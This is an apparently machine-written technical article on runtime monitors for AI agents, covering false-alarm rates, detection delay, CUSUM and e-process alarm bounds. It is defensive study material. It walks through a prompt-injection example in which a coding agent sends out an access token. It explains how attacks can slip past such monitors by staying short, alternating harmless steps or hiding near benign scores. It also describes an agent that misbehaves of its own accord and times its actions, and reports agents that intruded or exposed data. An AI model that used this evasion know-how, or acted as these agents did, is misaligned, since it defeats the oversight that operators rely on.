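# Benchmarking runtime monitors for AI systems when the attack distribution is unknown

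## What a runtime monitor does and how its errors are counted

A runtime monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or internal states while the system runs, and can raise an alarm. Developers also restrict AI systems in advance, for example by confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that such restrictions depend on somebody having predicted the failure, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. In this field, an attack is any episode that the monitor should catch, whether an outsider, a user or the AI system itself causes it.

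Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Detection delay is the time or number of steps from the start of an attack to the next alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor alarms when no attack is under way. Neither means much alone, because a monitor can eliminate delay by alarming at every step, or eliminate false alarms by never alarming. Statisticians have studied the trade-off between the two since the 1950s, with factory inspection as an early use. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should watch deployed language models in the same way. This is difficult because nobody has a reliable list of future attacks.

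### From a score to an alarm

For example, a runtime monitor might oversee a coding agent, a language model that works through a programming task by editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. A run is one task from start to finish. The monitor checks each action before it executes and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.8, any score above that raises an alarm.

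Monitors differ in what they read. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses only what an outside observer can record, such as the text of each step, the model's uncertainty about its words and the tools it calls. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, reads the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the model writes anything, so the score is available before the action exists. Auto mode for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a real product close to the running example. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model acts as a classifier that judges each risky action before it runs, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action,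 and they removed tool results because these can contain hostile instructions.

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows this on recorded runs of a coding agent, scored by cycle rate, which measures how much a run loops. At a threshold of 0.957, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the failed runs. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of them, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The strict setting suits an automatic reset of the agent, where a false alarm does more harm, and the loose one suits a message to a human who will check. A threshold, together with the delay and false-alarm rate it produces, is called an operating point. Some monitors apply the threshold to a running total instead of a single score. Dubey's monitor, for example, uses CUSUM, which adds up small surprises over many steps.

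An alarm has no effect until something acts on it. In the running example, the system might block the action, pause the run or send the record to a human reviewer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also lists a warning, a rollback and a shutdown. Auto mode blocks the action and instructs the agent to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it stops the agent and prompts the human. The response determines how much a false alarm disrupts the work. In auto mode, a false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic notes that if every false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4% of actions would be a serious problem for long tasks.

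### Four moments in an attack

Suppose the coding agent fetches a web page where someone has planted an instruction to send out the company's access token. The run might then go as follows.

| Action | What happens | Score | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The agent fetches the page | 0.05 | Onset |
| 13–14 | The agent edits source files as before | 0.04 | |
| 15 | The agent prints its environment variables, the token among them | 0.62 | First visible sign |
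| 16 | The agent copies the token into a new file | 0.71 | |
| 17 | The agent starts to upload the file to an unknown server | 0.96 | Alarm |
| 25 minutes later | A reviewer revokes the token | | Effective response |

Onset is the moment the attack begins under a stated rule, which here is that hostile text has reached the agent. Detection delay is the number of actions from onset to alarm, here five. The first visible sign is the point where the monitor's input starts to differ from that of a benign run. For a monitor that reads only actions, the first three actions of delay came before this sign, so no threshold could have removed them. The other two are due to the monitor itself. A threshold of 0.6 would have removed them, but it would also have raised an alarm whenever a benign run printed its environment variables. For a monitor that also read the fetched pages, the first visible sign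 could have come at action 12.

The effective response is the first intervention that stops or limits the harm. If the system holds action 17 until the monitor has scored it, the alarm and the response happen at the same time and the token never leaves. If the system only notifies a reviewer, the upload goes through and the token is exposed for 25 minutes. The detection delay is five actions in both cases.

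*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for simulated robot arms by restarting failed runs from regularly saved checkpoints and recording how often the robot still finished the task. For one robot policy on one set of tasks, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained any checkpoint from which carrying on had about an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre raised the number to 34. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on which responses are available. The paper also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable if the robot stops and starts afresh after each alarm. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs before the needless resets outweighed its benefit. That figure is specific to robots that mostly succeed and to the assumed penalty for a reset, but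 the same calculation applies to any monitor whose alarms interrupt useful work.

The rule for onset also changes the measured delay. In Raghav's experiments, one agent presses another to reveal a secret. In one episode, the second agent refuses for several rounds and then posts the secret in the sixth. An alarm on the model call that leaks has no delay if onset is that call, but it is several rounds late if onset is the first request for the secret. Raghav tested the monitor on three outcomes: a leak in the current call, a leak in the current round or the next, and a leak at any point in the episode. The monitor was accurate on the leaking call but weak at predicting whether an episode would ever leak.

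An attack that never raises an alarm has no delay, so the average delay excludes it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the moment when a model starts inventing facts as an onset. Its trained detector raises an alarm after 11–13 tokens (pieces of words), but this figure covers only the onsets it catches. Missing the attacks that are slow to detect would lower a monitor's average delay, so a delay figure should be reported with a miss rate.

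### Per action, per run and per day

Suppose the coding agent's monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions, and the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day in runs of 50. The monitor then raises 100 false alarms a day, or about one every 14 minutes. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^50, or 4.9%. The same error rate can be stated as an average run length of 1,000 actions, a term from quickest detection theory for the mean time to the first alarm when no attack happens.

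The gap between the per-item and per-task false alarm rates widens quickly for noisier monitors. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if false alarms are independent, a 5% rate per item becomes 22.6% for a task with five items, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Without independence, the rate per task can lie anywhere between the rate per item and that rate multiplied by the number of items, capped at 100%. False alarms tend to cluster, because one odd but innocent task can set off several, and this lowers the rate per task. The effect still remains large. Raghav's monitor flagged 5% of harmless calls at its threshold, and halting on any alarm would have stopped most harmless episodes.

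The same kind of monitor can look very different when its blocks are counted per action and per session. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would by itself produce that share in sessions of about 26 checked actions. The 10% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate per session, because some of Gusto's blocks were presumably right and the two figures come from different users.

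For a monitor that can stop a run, the rate per run is usually the one that matters. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk this way, as the probability that a safe sequence raises an alarm at any step. Clock time needs separate care because agents act at irregular intervals. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) varied the time between an agent's actions for monitors that accumulate a quantity and have settings calibrated in clock time. The monitors either alarmed constantly or never alarmed, and they switched between the two within a tenfold change in that interval.

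### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Now let one real attack a week hit the coding agents, and let the monitor catch 90% of attacks, with one alarm each. In an average week the company sees 0.9 true alarms and 700 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 700) ≈ 0.13%,

or about one in 780. A monitor that caught every attack would raise the share only to 0.14%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 actions to about one in 780,000.

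Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, first applied this argument to detecting break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Because intrusions are rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness far more than missed intrusions do. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. With a rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real for a perfect detector and 58% for one that catches only 70% of intrusions.

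Axelsson also suspected that security staff would ignore a system long before its false alarms became too many to investigate, but the only available studies were of power stations, mills and ships. Anthropic has since gathered some direct evidence by having 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, as Axelsson expected. The overall refusal rate may not carry over to real use, because the testers were not guarding their own code and Anthropic sells the automated check that did better in the same study.

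Benchmarks can hide the problem because they usually contain far more attacks or failures than real use does. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and 97–99% of the detector's alarms were correct. If the same detector were set to a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of its alarms would be correct when 5% of runs failed, and 6% when 1% of runs failed.

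### What "unknown" means

The attack distribution describes how likely each kind of attack is and what data each kind produces. An operator can be ignorant of it in four ways.

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way, and the operator may not know which families will occur. Axelsson reports that when Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks.

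Without knowing how often attacks occur, nobody can calculate the share of alarms that are real. With one attack a day instead of one a week, the 0.13% above becomes 0.9%. The delay for any given attack and the false-alarm rate per action don't depend on attack frequency.

Even for a familiar attack family, the operator may not know what data a real attack would produce. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After improvements, the classifier missed 7% of them, but Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic. The alternative is to collect real cases, which are scarce. In its first evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee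 or a later check had noticed.

Finally, the attacker may adapt to the monitor. Axelsson describes intruders who vary a known technique to get past a published detection rule, and others who gradually train a self-learning detector to treat their activity as normal. The attack distribution then depends on the monitor, so even a complete record of past attacks would not determine the delay for the next one.

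### What remains measurable without an attack

The false-alarm rate is defined for periods without an attack, so none of these four gaps enters its definition. An operator can measure it by counting the alarms in an attack-free run, meaning a recording or test period that certainly contains no attack. Dubey uses such runs to set the threshold, listing the highest score from each one and choosing a threshold that only the permitted share of runs exceeds. Delay is an average over attacks, so it can't be measured on attack-free runs, which have no onset to count from. An average measured on a sample of attacks describes only that sample.

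*AgentForesight* (2026) counts false alarms on safe runs and checks whether alarms on unsafe runs identify the decisive step. Its own model alarmed on 2.37% of the safe runs and identified the decisive step in 59.51% of the unsafe ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model in the same role, was nearly as accurate on the step (53.99%) but alarmed on 43.20% of the safe runs. Recordings of safe runs are enough to reveal the difference in false alarms, whereas comparing accuracy on the step requires failed runs with the decisive step marked.

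However, attack-free data have to resemble the deployment. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model and moved it to another with the same tasks and tools, where it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. In *CURA* (2026), the false-alarm rate tripled after a similar move with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Gao chose thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate and got 18.7–20.0% on the test data. The attack-free data also must not contain unnoticed attacks. If the monitor flags one, the alarm is counted as false, and an operator who raises the threshold to silence it tunes the monitor to miss that attack.

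### The kinds of evidence

If the data before and after onset follow known distributions, theory gives the shortest possible delay at a given false-alarm rate. For invented facts, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* puts this minimum at about 1.3 tokens for a 1% rate, well below the delays it measured. A labelled benchmark is a collection of runs with the attacks marked, and their onsets too if it is to measure delay. Its results cover only the attacks it contains, and developers can tune their monitors to those. In a blind competition, the organisers prevent such tuning by hiding the attacks, their timing and the labels from the people who build the monitors, but they still have to choose the attacks.

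Observing deployed systems gives false-alarm rates on real traffic. It is much weaker on misses, because an attack that raised no alarm may never be noticed. Incident reports describe attacks that nobody staged to test the monitor, such as the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's evaluation agents, but they are few and cover only what somebody discovered. Their timings also need interpretation. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Those two hours run from exposure to discovery, and calculating a detection delay would require logs that show when the incident began and when the first alarm was raised.

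## The theory of fast detection when the attack is known

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how soon a monitor can detect a change for a given rate of false alarms. In its basic model, the monitor receives one observation per step, such as the suspicion score of an agent's latest action. The observations are independent, and their distribution switches at some step from f0, which describes benign behaviour, to f1, which describes the attack. The operator knows both distributions but not when the switch happens. After each observation, a stopping rule either raises an alarm or waits for the next one, based only on the observations so far. Operators of AI systems rarely know f1, but the case where it is known shows what the shortest possible delay depends on.

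*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with simulated scores whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500 while their variance stays at 1. The rise is too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 steps later. A threshold of 1 would have shortened that delay, but CUSUM had already raised a false alarm at step 112.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

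The evidence in a single observation x is the log-likelihood ratio, log f1(x)/f0(x), where f1 is the density of x under attack and f0 is its density in benign use. It is positive if x is more likely under attack and negative if less likely. Before an attack, the evidence is negative on average. After the attack starts, its average is positive and equals the KL divergence KL(f1, f0). If scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and the attack shifts their mean from 0 to μ, the evidence is μx − μ²/2 and the KL divergence is μ²/2.

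The oldest rule, the Shewhart chart from factory inspection, raises an alarm when the latest observation alone is extreme enough. Most score thresholds on AI monitors work the same way. The rule discards weak evidence, so it is slow to detect an attack that shifts every score a little. For a mean shift of 1 and an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 steps, the threshold must be about 3.7, and an attack then continues for an average of about 300 steps before a score exceeds it, compared with about 18 steps before CUSUM detects it.

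The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. Its derivation starts with the running total of the evidence, S_t. This total drifts downwards before the onset and upwards afterwards, so its lowest point lies near the onset. Page's rule tracks how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far:

W_t = S_t − min(S_0, …, S_t).

This height is also the largest amount of evidence that any guess about the onset can collect, so CUSUM in effect picks the most likely onset at every step. Nobody needs to store the history to compute it. If the total reaches a new low, the height is zero, and otherwise it changes by the latest piece of evidence. Hence

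W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log f1(x_t)/f0(x_t)), with W_0 = 0,

and the monitor alarms when W_t reaches a threshold b. The following invented scores show the calculation for a mean shift of 1, where the evidence is x − 0.5. The attack starts at step 4 and the threshold is 3.

| Step | Score x | Evidence | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 (onset) | 1.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
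| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 (alarm) | 1.7 | +1.2 | 3.6 |

A CUSUM threshold of b guarantees an ARL of at least e^b. This follows from a betting argument. At every step, a gambler stakes a new dollar on the attack starting at that moment and leaves all earlier stakes in play. Each observation multiplies the stakes by f1(x)/f0(x). Without an attack, this factor averages 1, so the game is fair and the gambler's holdings equal, on average, the number of dollars staked, which is the number of steps. When CUSUM alarms, the stake on the most likely onset alone is worth at least e^b. The gambler must therefore have staked at least e^b dollars on average, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, use this argument for a related rule, Shiryaev–Roberts, which alarms on the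 gambler's total holdings instead of the largest single stake. The argument requires the true f0 but works with any f1, so it is also useful when the attack is unknown.

After onset, W rises by KL(f1, f0) per step on average, so the delay before it reaches the threshold b is about b / KL(f1, f0) steps. This first-order approximation leaves out a constant that accounts for W's starting position and how far the last step overshoots the threshold.

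### What the attacker knows about the right moment

Whether CUSUM is the best rule depends on how one averages the delay, because an attack that starts at one moment may be easier to catch than one that starts at another. The table lists three common criteria, where T is the step of the alarm and ν is the step of the onset.

| Criterion | Delay to minimise | Limit on false alarms | Timing of the attack |
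|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | Mean of T − ν, counting early alarms as zero, over a known prior for ν | Probability of an alarm before ν | Random, with known odds |
| Pollak | Mean of T − ν given no alarm before ν, for the worst ν | ARL | Any fixed step |
| Lorden | Mean of T − ν for the worst ν and the worst observations before ν | ARL | May depend on everything observed so far |

Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change* traces Shiryaev's solution to 1963. The solution assumes a geometric prior, in which an attack that hasn't begun yet has the same chance ρ of beginning at every step. The best rule updates the probability that the attack is already under way and alarms once this passes a fixed level. The prior raises this probability over time, so if attacks were frequent and the scores nearly useless, the best monitor would practically ignore the scores and alarm after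 a roughly fixed number of steps. With ρ at 1%, for instance, the prior alone puts the chance that no attack has started below 1% after 459 steps. Operators of AI systems seldom know how often attacks occur, so ρ is hard to determine.

The criteria of Lorden (1971) and Pollak (1985) need no prior on when the attack starts. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, showed that the start time may depend on all the observations so far under Lorden's criterion, but on none of them under Pollak's or Shiryaev's. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the difference between Lorden's and Pollak's criteria in terms of an adversary, who under Lorden's can see the observations and under Pollak's knows only how well the monitor performs.

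In the running example of a coding agent, someone who plants a hostile instruction on a web page can't see the agent's scores when the agent fetches the page, so Pollak's criterion fits. Lorden's criterion fits an agent that misbehaves of its own accord, because the agent knows every action it has taken and could wait until its recent record looks especially harmless. Critics consider Lorden's criterion too pessimistic, since it gives a delay at least as long as Pollak's for any given rule. Moustakides replies that a milder criterion doesn't help if it makes a false assumption about timing. This seems right for monitors of AI agents, at least where the agent itself is the suspected attacker. But even Lorden's criterion lets the attacker choose only when the attack starts. The data then follow f1, so none of the three criteria covers an attacker who can also shape the data.

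CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, meaning that no rule with at least the same ARL has a smaller worst-case delay. Lorden had proved this only in the limit of ever rarer false alarms. Moustakides (1986) proved it without that limit in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. The theorem requires independent observations and known distributions f0 and f1. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, it holds for any ARL of at least one step, provided that the threshold is set to give exactly that ARL.

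Pollak's version of the problem proved harder to solve exactly. Variants of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule approach the optimum as the ARL grows, but the exact optimum for a finite ARL was known only in special cases. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, characterises it in general and shows how to compute rules arbitrarily close to it. In one model with two possible observations, the optimal rule beats every Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold. The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less, but it depends on when attacks come. *Beyond boundaries* reports a comparison in which CUSUM was faster for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones.

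CUSUM is slowest to detect an attack that begins when W is zero, and W is zero at the start of every run. An evaluator can therefore measure the worst-case delay by starting the simulated attack at step 1. Inserting attacks at random points gives a shorter average delay, because W is sometimes already above zero. It also makes the attack's timing unrelated to the data, and Moustakides warns that such simulations favour rules that rely on this assumption.

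Sometimes the operator has information about the attack's timing that none of these criteria use. Moustakides also considers changes that can happen only at certain observable events. A hostile web page can affect the coding agent only after the agent has fetched a page, so a monitor for that attack could rule out onsets at all other steps. It should then be able to do better than plain CUSUM.

### What rarer false alarms and weaker signals cost

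To guarantee an ARL of 10,000 steps, the operator sets b to log 10,000, which is 9.21. For 1,000,000 steps, b is 13.82. Dividing by the KL divergence gives the approximate delays for normal scores with variance 1:

| Shift in the mean | KL divergence | Delay at an ARL of 10,000 | Delay at an ARL of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 steps | 28 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 steps | 111 steps |
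| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,842 steps | 2,763 steps |

These delays are somewhat longer than necessary because e^b is only a lower bound on the ARL, so the real ARL at these thresholds is higher than the target. An operator can shorten the delays by lowering the threshold until simulated benign data give exactly the target ARL.

Across each row of the table, false alarms become a hundred times rarer while the delay increases by only half. Delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so each further factor of 100 in the ARL adds the same number of steps, about 9 for a shift of 1. Down each column, delay is inversely proportional to the KL divergence. Halving the shift divides the divergence by four, so the delay becomes four times as long.

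Simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee agree closely with the logarithmic rule. They tested Shiryaev's rule on a mean shift of 1 with a 1% chance of onset per step. When the probability of a false alarm fell from 0.056% to 0.00056%, the mean delay rose from 18.6 to 27.6 steps. The theory predicts an increase of 9.0 steps, and the simulations gave 9.05. They measured false alarms by probability rather than ARL, but the delay follows the same logarithmic rule under either measure.

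Better tuning can't remove this trade-off. Veeravalli and Banerjee report Lai's result that, as false alarms become rare, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below log(ARL) / KL(f1, f0) under either Pollak's or Lorden's criterion. An operator who wants faster alarms can therefore lower the threshold or find a more informative score. Suppose the delay is 18 steps and the operator can accept only 9. Lowering the threshold enough to halve the delay would cut the guaranteed ARL from 10,000 steps to 100. Doubling the KL divergence, perhaps by letting the monitor read the pages that the agent fetches, would halve the delay without changing the ARL.

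For the company whose coding agents take 100,000 actions a day, an ARL of 10,000 means up to ten false alarms a day, and an ARL of 1,000,000 means one every ten days at most. For half of its alarms to be real, the company needed about one false alarm per 780,000 actions. At that rate, detecting a shift of 1 takes about 27 steps. That delay is short by statistical standards, but the company's runs last only 50 actions, so an attack that begins in the second half of a run will usually escape detection. At a shift of 0.1, the delay is many times longer than the run, and a monitor that restarts with each run has almost no chance of catching the attack at any useful ARL.

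### From average run length to the risk in one run

The ARL also gives the chance of a false alarm within one run. For CUSUM with a high threshold and independent observations, the time to the first false alarm follows roughly an exponential distribution. Xie and colleagues give the resulting conversion:

P(false alarm within m steps) ≈ 1 − exp(−m / ARL).

At an ARL of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is 2.0% in a run of 200 steps and 0.5% in a run of 50 steps. At an ARL of 1,000,000, the chance for 200 steps falls to 0.02%.

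The formula is only approximate for very short runs and low thresholds, because W starts at zero and needs a few steps to approach the threshold. It can fail badly when tasks differ. If benign actions look suspicious on 10% of tasks, such as database migrations, and the ARL is only 100 steps on those tasks but 11,100 on the rest, the average is still 10,000. But a migration of 200 steps has an 86% chance of a false alarm, and over all tasks of this length the chance is about 10% instead of 2%. This doesn't show in the average because a few very long waits offset many short ones. An operator who cares about interrupted tasks should therefore measure the rate per run directly, for each kind of task. Estimating the ARL is harder, since most recordings are much shorter than the ARL.

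### Where agent data break the assumptions

An agent's successive actions are not independent. Xie argues that each response of a deployed language model depends on the whole interaction so far, so a monitor should look for changes in the distribution of the next score given the past. CUSUM extends to this case by replacing f0(x) and f1(x) with the probabilities of the next observation given all earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the bound of e^b on the ARL still holds, and that under some further conditions the delay is about b divided by the long-run average evidence per step. However, the operator now has to know how likely each action is after any possible history.

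Ignoring the dependence can invalidate the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the correlation between benign scores is 0.5 one step apart and halves with each further step. Sums of many such scores have three times the variance they would have if the scores were independent, and the exponent in the ARL shrinks to about a third. A threshold of 9.21, which would guarantee an average of at least 10,000 steps before a false alarm under independence, then gives a few hundred at most.

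Dependence between steps can also hide an attack. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes two measurements that each follow their own previous value before the change. Afterwards, each follows the other's previous value, one of them with its sign reversed. The variance of both measurements and the correlation between them at any one step stay the same. With normally distributed noise, a monitor that judges each step in isolation therefore gets no evidence of the change, however long it waits. Something similar can happen with the coding agent, where reading a credentials file and uploading a file may both be routine, and only their order reveals the attack.

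The theory also assumes a stable baseline, but Xie lists changes in users, prompts, retrieved documents and the model itself, any of which can shift the scores without an attack. CUSUM is sensitive to these shifts because it accumulates small deviations whatever their cause. If a monitor is built to detect a shift of 1, a benign drift of 0.5 raises the average evidence per step from −0.5 to zero. W then no longer tends to fall, and it reaches the alarm threshold of 9.21 after roughly 100 steps. With a larger drift, W rises steadily and the monitor raises false alarms in run after run.

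Finally, in the classical model, a single change lasts until the alarm, but the theft of the access token in the running example was over within six actions. An attack that shifts the mean by 1 for six steps adds only about 3 units of evidence, well below a threshold of 9.21, and W falls again once the agent returns to its task. The attack would have to shift the mean by about 1.75 to reach that threshold in six steps. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by alternating hostile and harmless steps, since at a shift of 1 the evidence from the two cancels out on average.

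When an alarm after the attack is worthless, average delay is the wrong thing to minimise, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out for short changes. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead maximises the chance of an alarm within a fixed number of steps after an onset, allows for several onsets, and still limits false alarms through the ARL. Its Pollak-type and Lorden-type versions differ, as the standard criteria do, in how they treat the history before the onset. If the harmful action does all its damage at once, the window is a single step and there is no evidence to accumulate across steps. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart is then optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a better chance of alarming at the step where the change occurs.

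## Which guarantees survive when the attack is unknown

Suppose an operator tunes CUSUM to an attack that raises the mean score by 1, but the real attack raises it by only 0.4. With a variance of 1, each score x adds x − 0.5 to the sum, so during the attack the sum drifts back toward zero by an average of 0.1 per step. Only an unusual run of high scores can carry it over the threshold. At a threshold of 9.21, which guarantees an average run length (ARL) of at least 10,000 steps, the delay is about 240 steps by a standard approximation. CUSUM tuned to a shift of 0.4 would take about 115.

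A stricter limit on false alarms makes this worse. For a guaranteed ARL of 1,000,000 steps, the delay is about 800 steps, compared with about 170 for the right tuning. The hundredfold increase in the ARL multiplies the delay (here by more than three) instead of adding a fixed number of steps.

This failure occurs whenever the attack's data are closer to the benign distribution f0 than to f1, the attack distribution the operator assumed. If the real attack has distribution g, the mean evidence per step is KL(g, f0) − KL(g, f1), which is negative when g is closer to f0. An attacker who knows the tuning can therefore keep the mean evidence negative by choosing such a g. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because it depends only on f0.

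### What the remedies cost in delay

A robust test covers a whole set of attacks by being tuned to the attack that is hardest to detect. If the set is every mean shift of at least 0.4, the hardest attack is a shift of exactly 0.4. A CUSUM tuned to 0.4 gains 0.4m − 0.08 in evidence per step on average from a true shift of m, so evidence grows for every attack in the set, and none takes longer to detect than the 0.4 shift. However, the test responds to strong attacks more slowly than one tuned to them, and it is less effective against shifts below 0.4. At a shift of 0.2, the average evidence per step is zero and the detection delay is nearly 600 steps. For more complicated sets, a single hardest attack may not exist.

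A mixture runs one detector for each of K possible attacks, averages their statistics, and takes the logarithm of the average. The average reaches the threshold no later than when any one detector's statistic reaches K times the threshold, so the mixture needs at most log K more evidence than that detector alone. With eight candidate shifts from 0.25 to 2, log K is about 2.1.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) needs no list of candidate shifts. For every possible onset, it picks the shift that best fits the scores since then and measures the evidence for that shift. Because the shift is fitted to the scores, even noise produces apparent evidence. A single benign score x yields x²/2, which averages +0.5, whereas a fixed shift of 1 would yield −0.5 on average. The threshold of log(ARL) is therefore no longer safe, and the operator has to find a higher one, for example by simulating benign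 data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) add in *E-detectors* that memory and computing time grow at least in proportion to the number of steps. Using only a fixed window of recent scores solves that problem, but the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown.

Another variant estimates the shift using only scores before the current one. Each bet is therefore chosen without using the score that settles it, so the game stays fair and the original threshold remains valid. With j earlier scores, error in the estimate reduces the evidence by 1/(2j) units on average, for a total of about 2.8 units over 150 steps.

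The table compares approximate delays in steps for normal scores with variance 1 and a guaranteed ARL of 10,000.

| Monitor | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to the true shift | 115 | 18 | 5 |
| CUSUM tuned to 1 | 240 | 18 | 6 |
| Robust CUSUM, tuned to 0.4 | 115 | 29 | 13 |
| Mixture of eight shifts | 150 | 23 | 6 |
| Shift estimated from earlier scores | 150 | 23 | 6 |

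Not knowing the size of the shift therefore increases the delay by roughly a quarter to a third. This result requires the operator to know that the attack will raise the mean of normally distributed scores, which is a strong assumption for an attack on an AI system.

### A false-alarm bound without an attack model

The benign distribution is rarely known exactly either, but an e-process requires only a class of benign distributions. An e-process is a non-negative quantity E_t computed from the data up to step t. Under every distribution in the class, its mean is at most 1 at whatever step an observer chooses to stop. For example, a gambler's wealth has this property if the gambler starts with one dollar, never borrows, and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable.

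Now let the monitor alarm at T, the first step at which E_t reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality limits the chance that this ever happens in benign use. For any number of steps n, stop at T or at n, whichever comes first. The mean of E at that moment is at most 1. But in every case where T came by step n, E is at least 1/α. Hence

1 ≥ mean of E at min(T, n) ≥ (1/α) · P(T ≤ n),

and so P(T ≤ n) ≤ α. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. No attack distribution appears anywhere in the proof.

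For the coding agent, the operator might claim only that a benign action has a mean suspicion score of at most 0.05, whatever happened before it. Each action multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(x − 0.05), where x is the score and λ sets the stake. In benign use this factor averages at most 1, so the wealth is an e-process for any λ from 0 to 20. Suppose the wealth is still $1 when the agent fetches the hostile page. With λ = 5, the six scores from the token theft (0.05, 0.04, 0.04, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.96) bring it to $15 after action 16 and $83 after action 17. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of runs, the threshold is $20 and the alarm comes at action 17. A 1% limit raises the threshold to $100, which the wealth doesn't reach, so the monitor misses the theft. With λ = 10, the alarm at the 5% limit would come one action earlier, but the gambler would also lose money twice as fast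 on scores below 0.05. The stake affects only the delay, not the false-alarm bound.

A 5% limit per run still permits 100 false alarms a day in the company's 2,000 daily runs. For a monitor that never restarts, the ARL is more practical. Shin and colleagues start a new e-process at every step and call the sum of these processes an e-detector. Raising an alarm when the e-detector reaches 1/α guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, by the same betting argument as for CUSUM.

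A monitor can also bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm in an endless stream. To do this, the gambler splits a single dollar among all possible attack onsets, so late onsets get tiny stakes. If the stake on step k is 1/(k(k+1)) dollars, an attack that begins at step 1,000 has to produce 13.8 extra units of evidence, which takes about 28 extra steps at a shift of 1. The delay grows without limit as the onset gets later.

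One demonstration of the e-detector uses the scores of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. The only baseline assumptions are that the team loses by at least one point on average and that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. This didn't require modeling the scores or knowing in advance how much the team would improve.

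The ARL guarantee covers an attacker who watches the data, chooses when to attack and adapts the attack to what has happened so far. The delay results are much narrower. They require light-tailed distributions, and the data after onset must be independent of the data before it.
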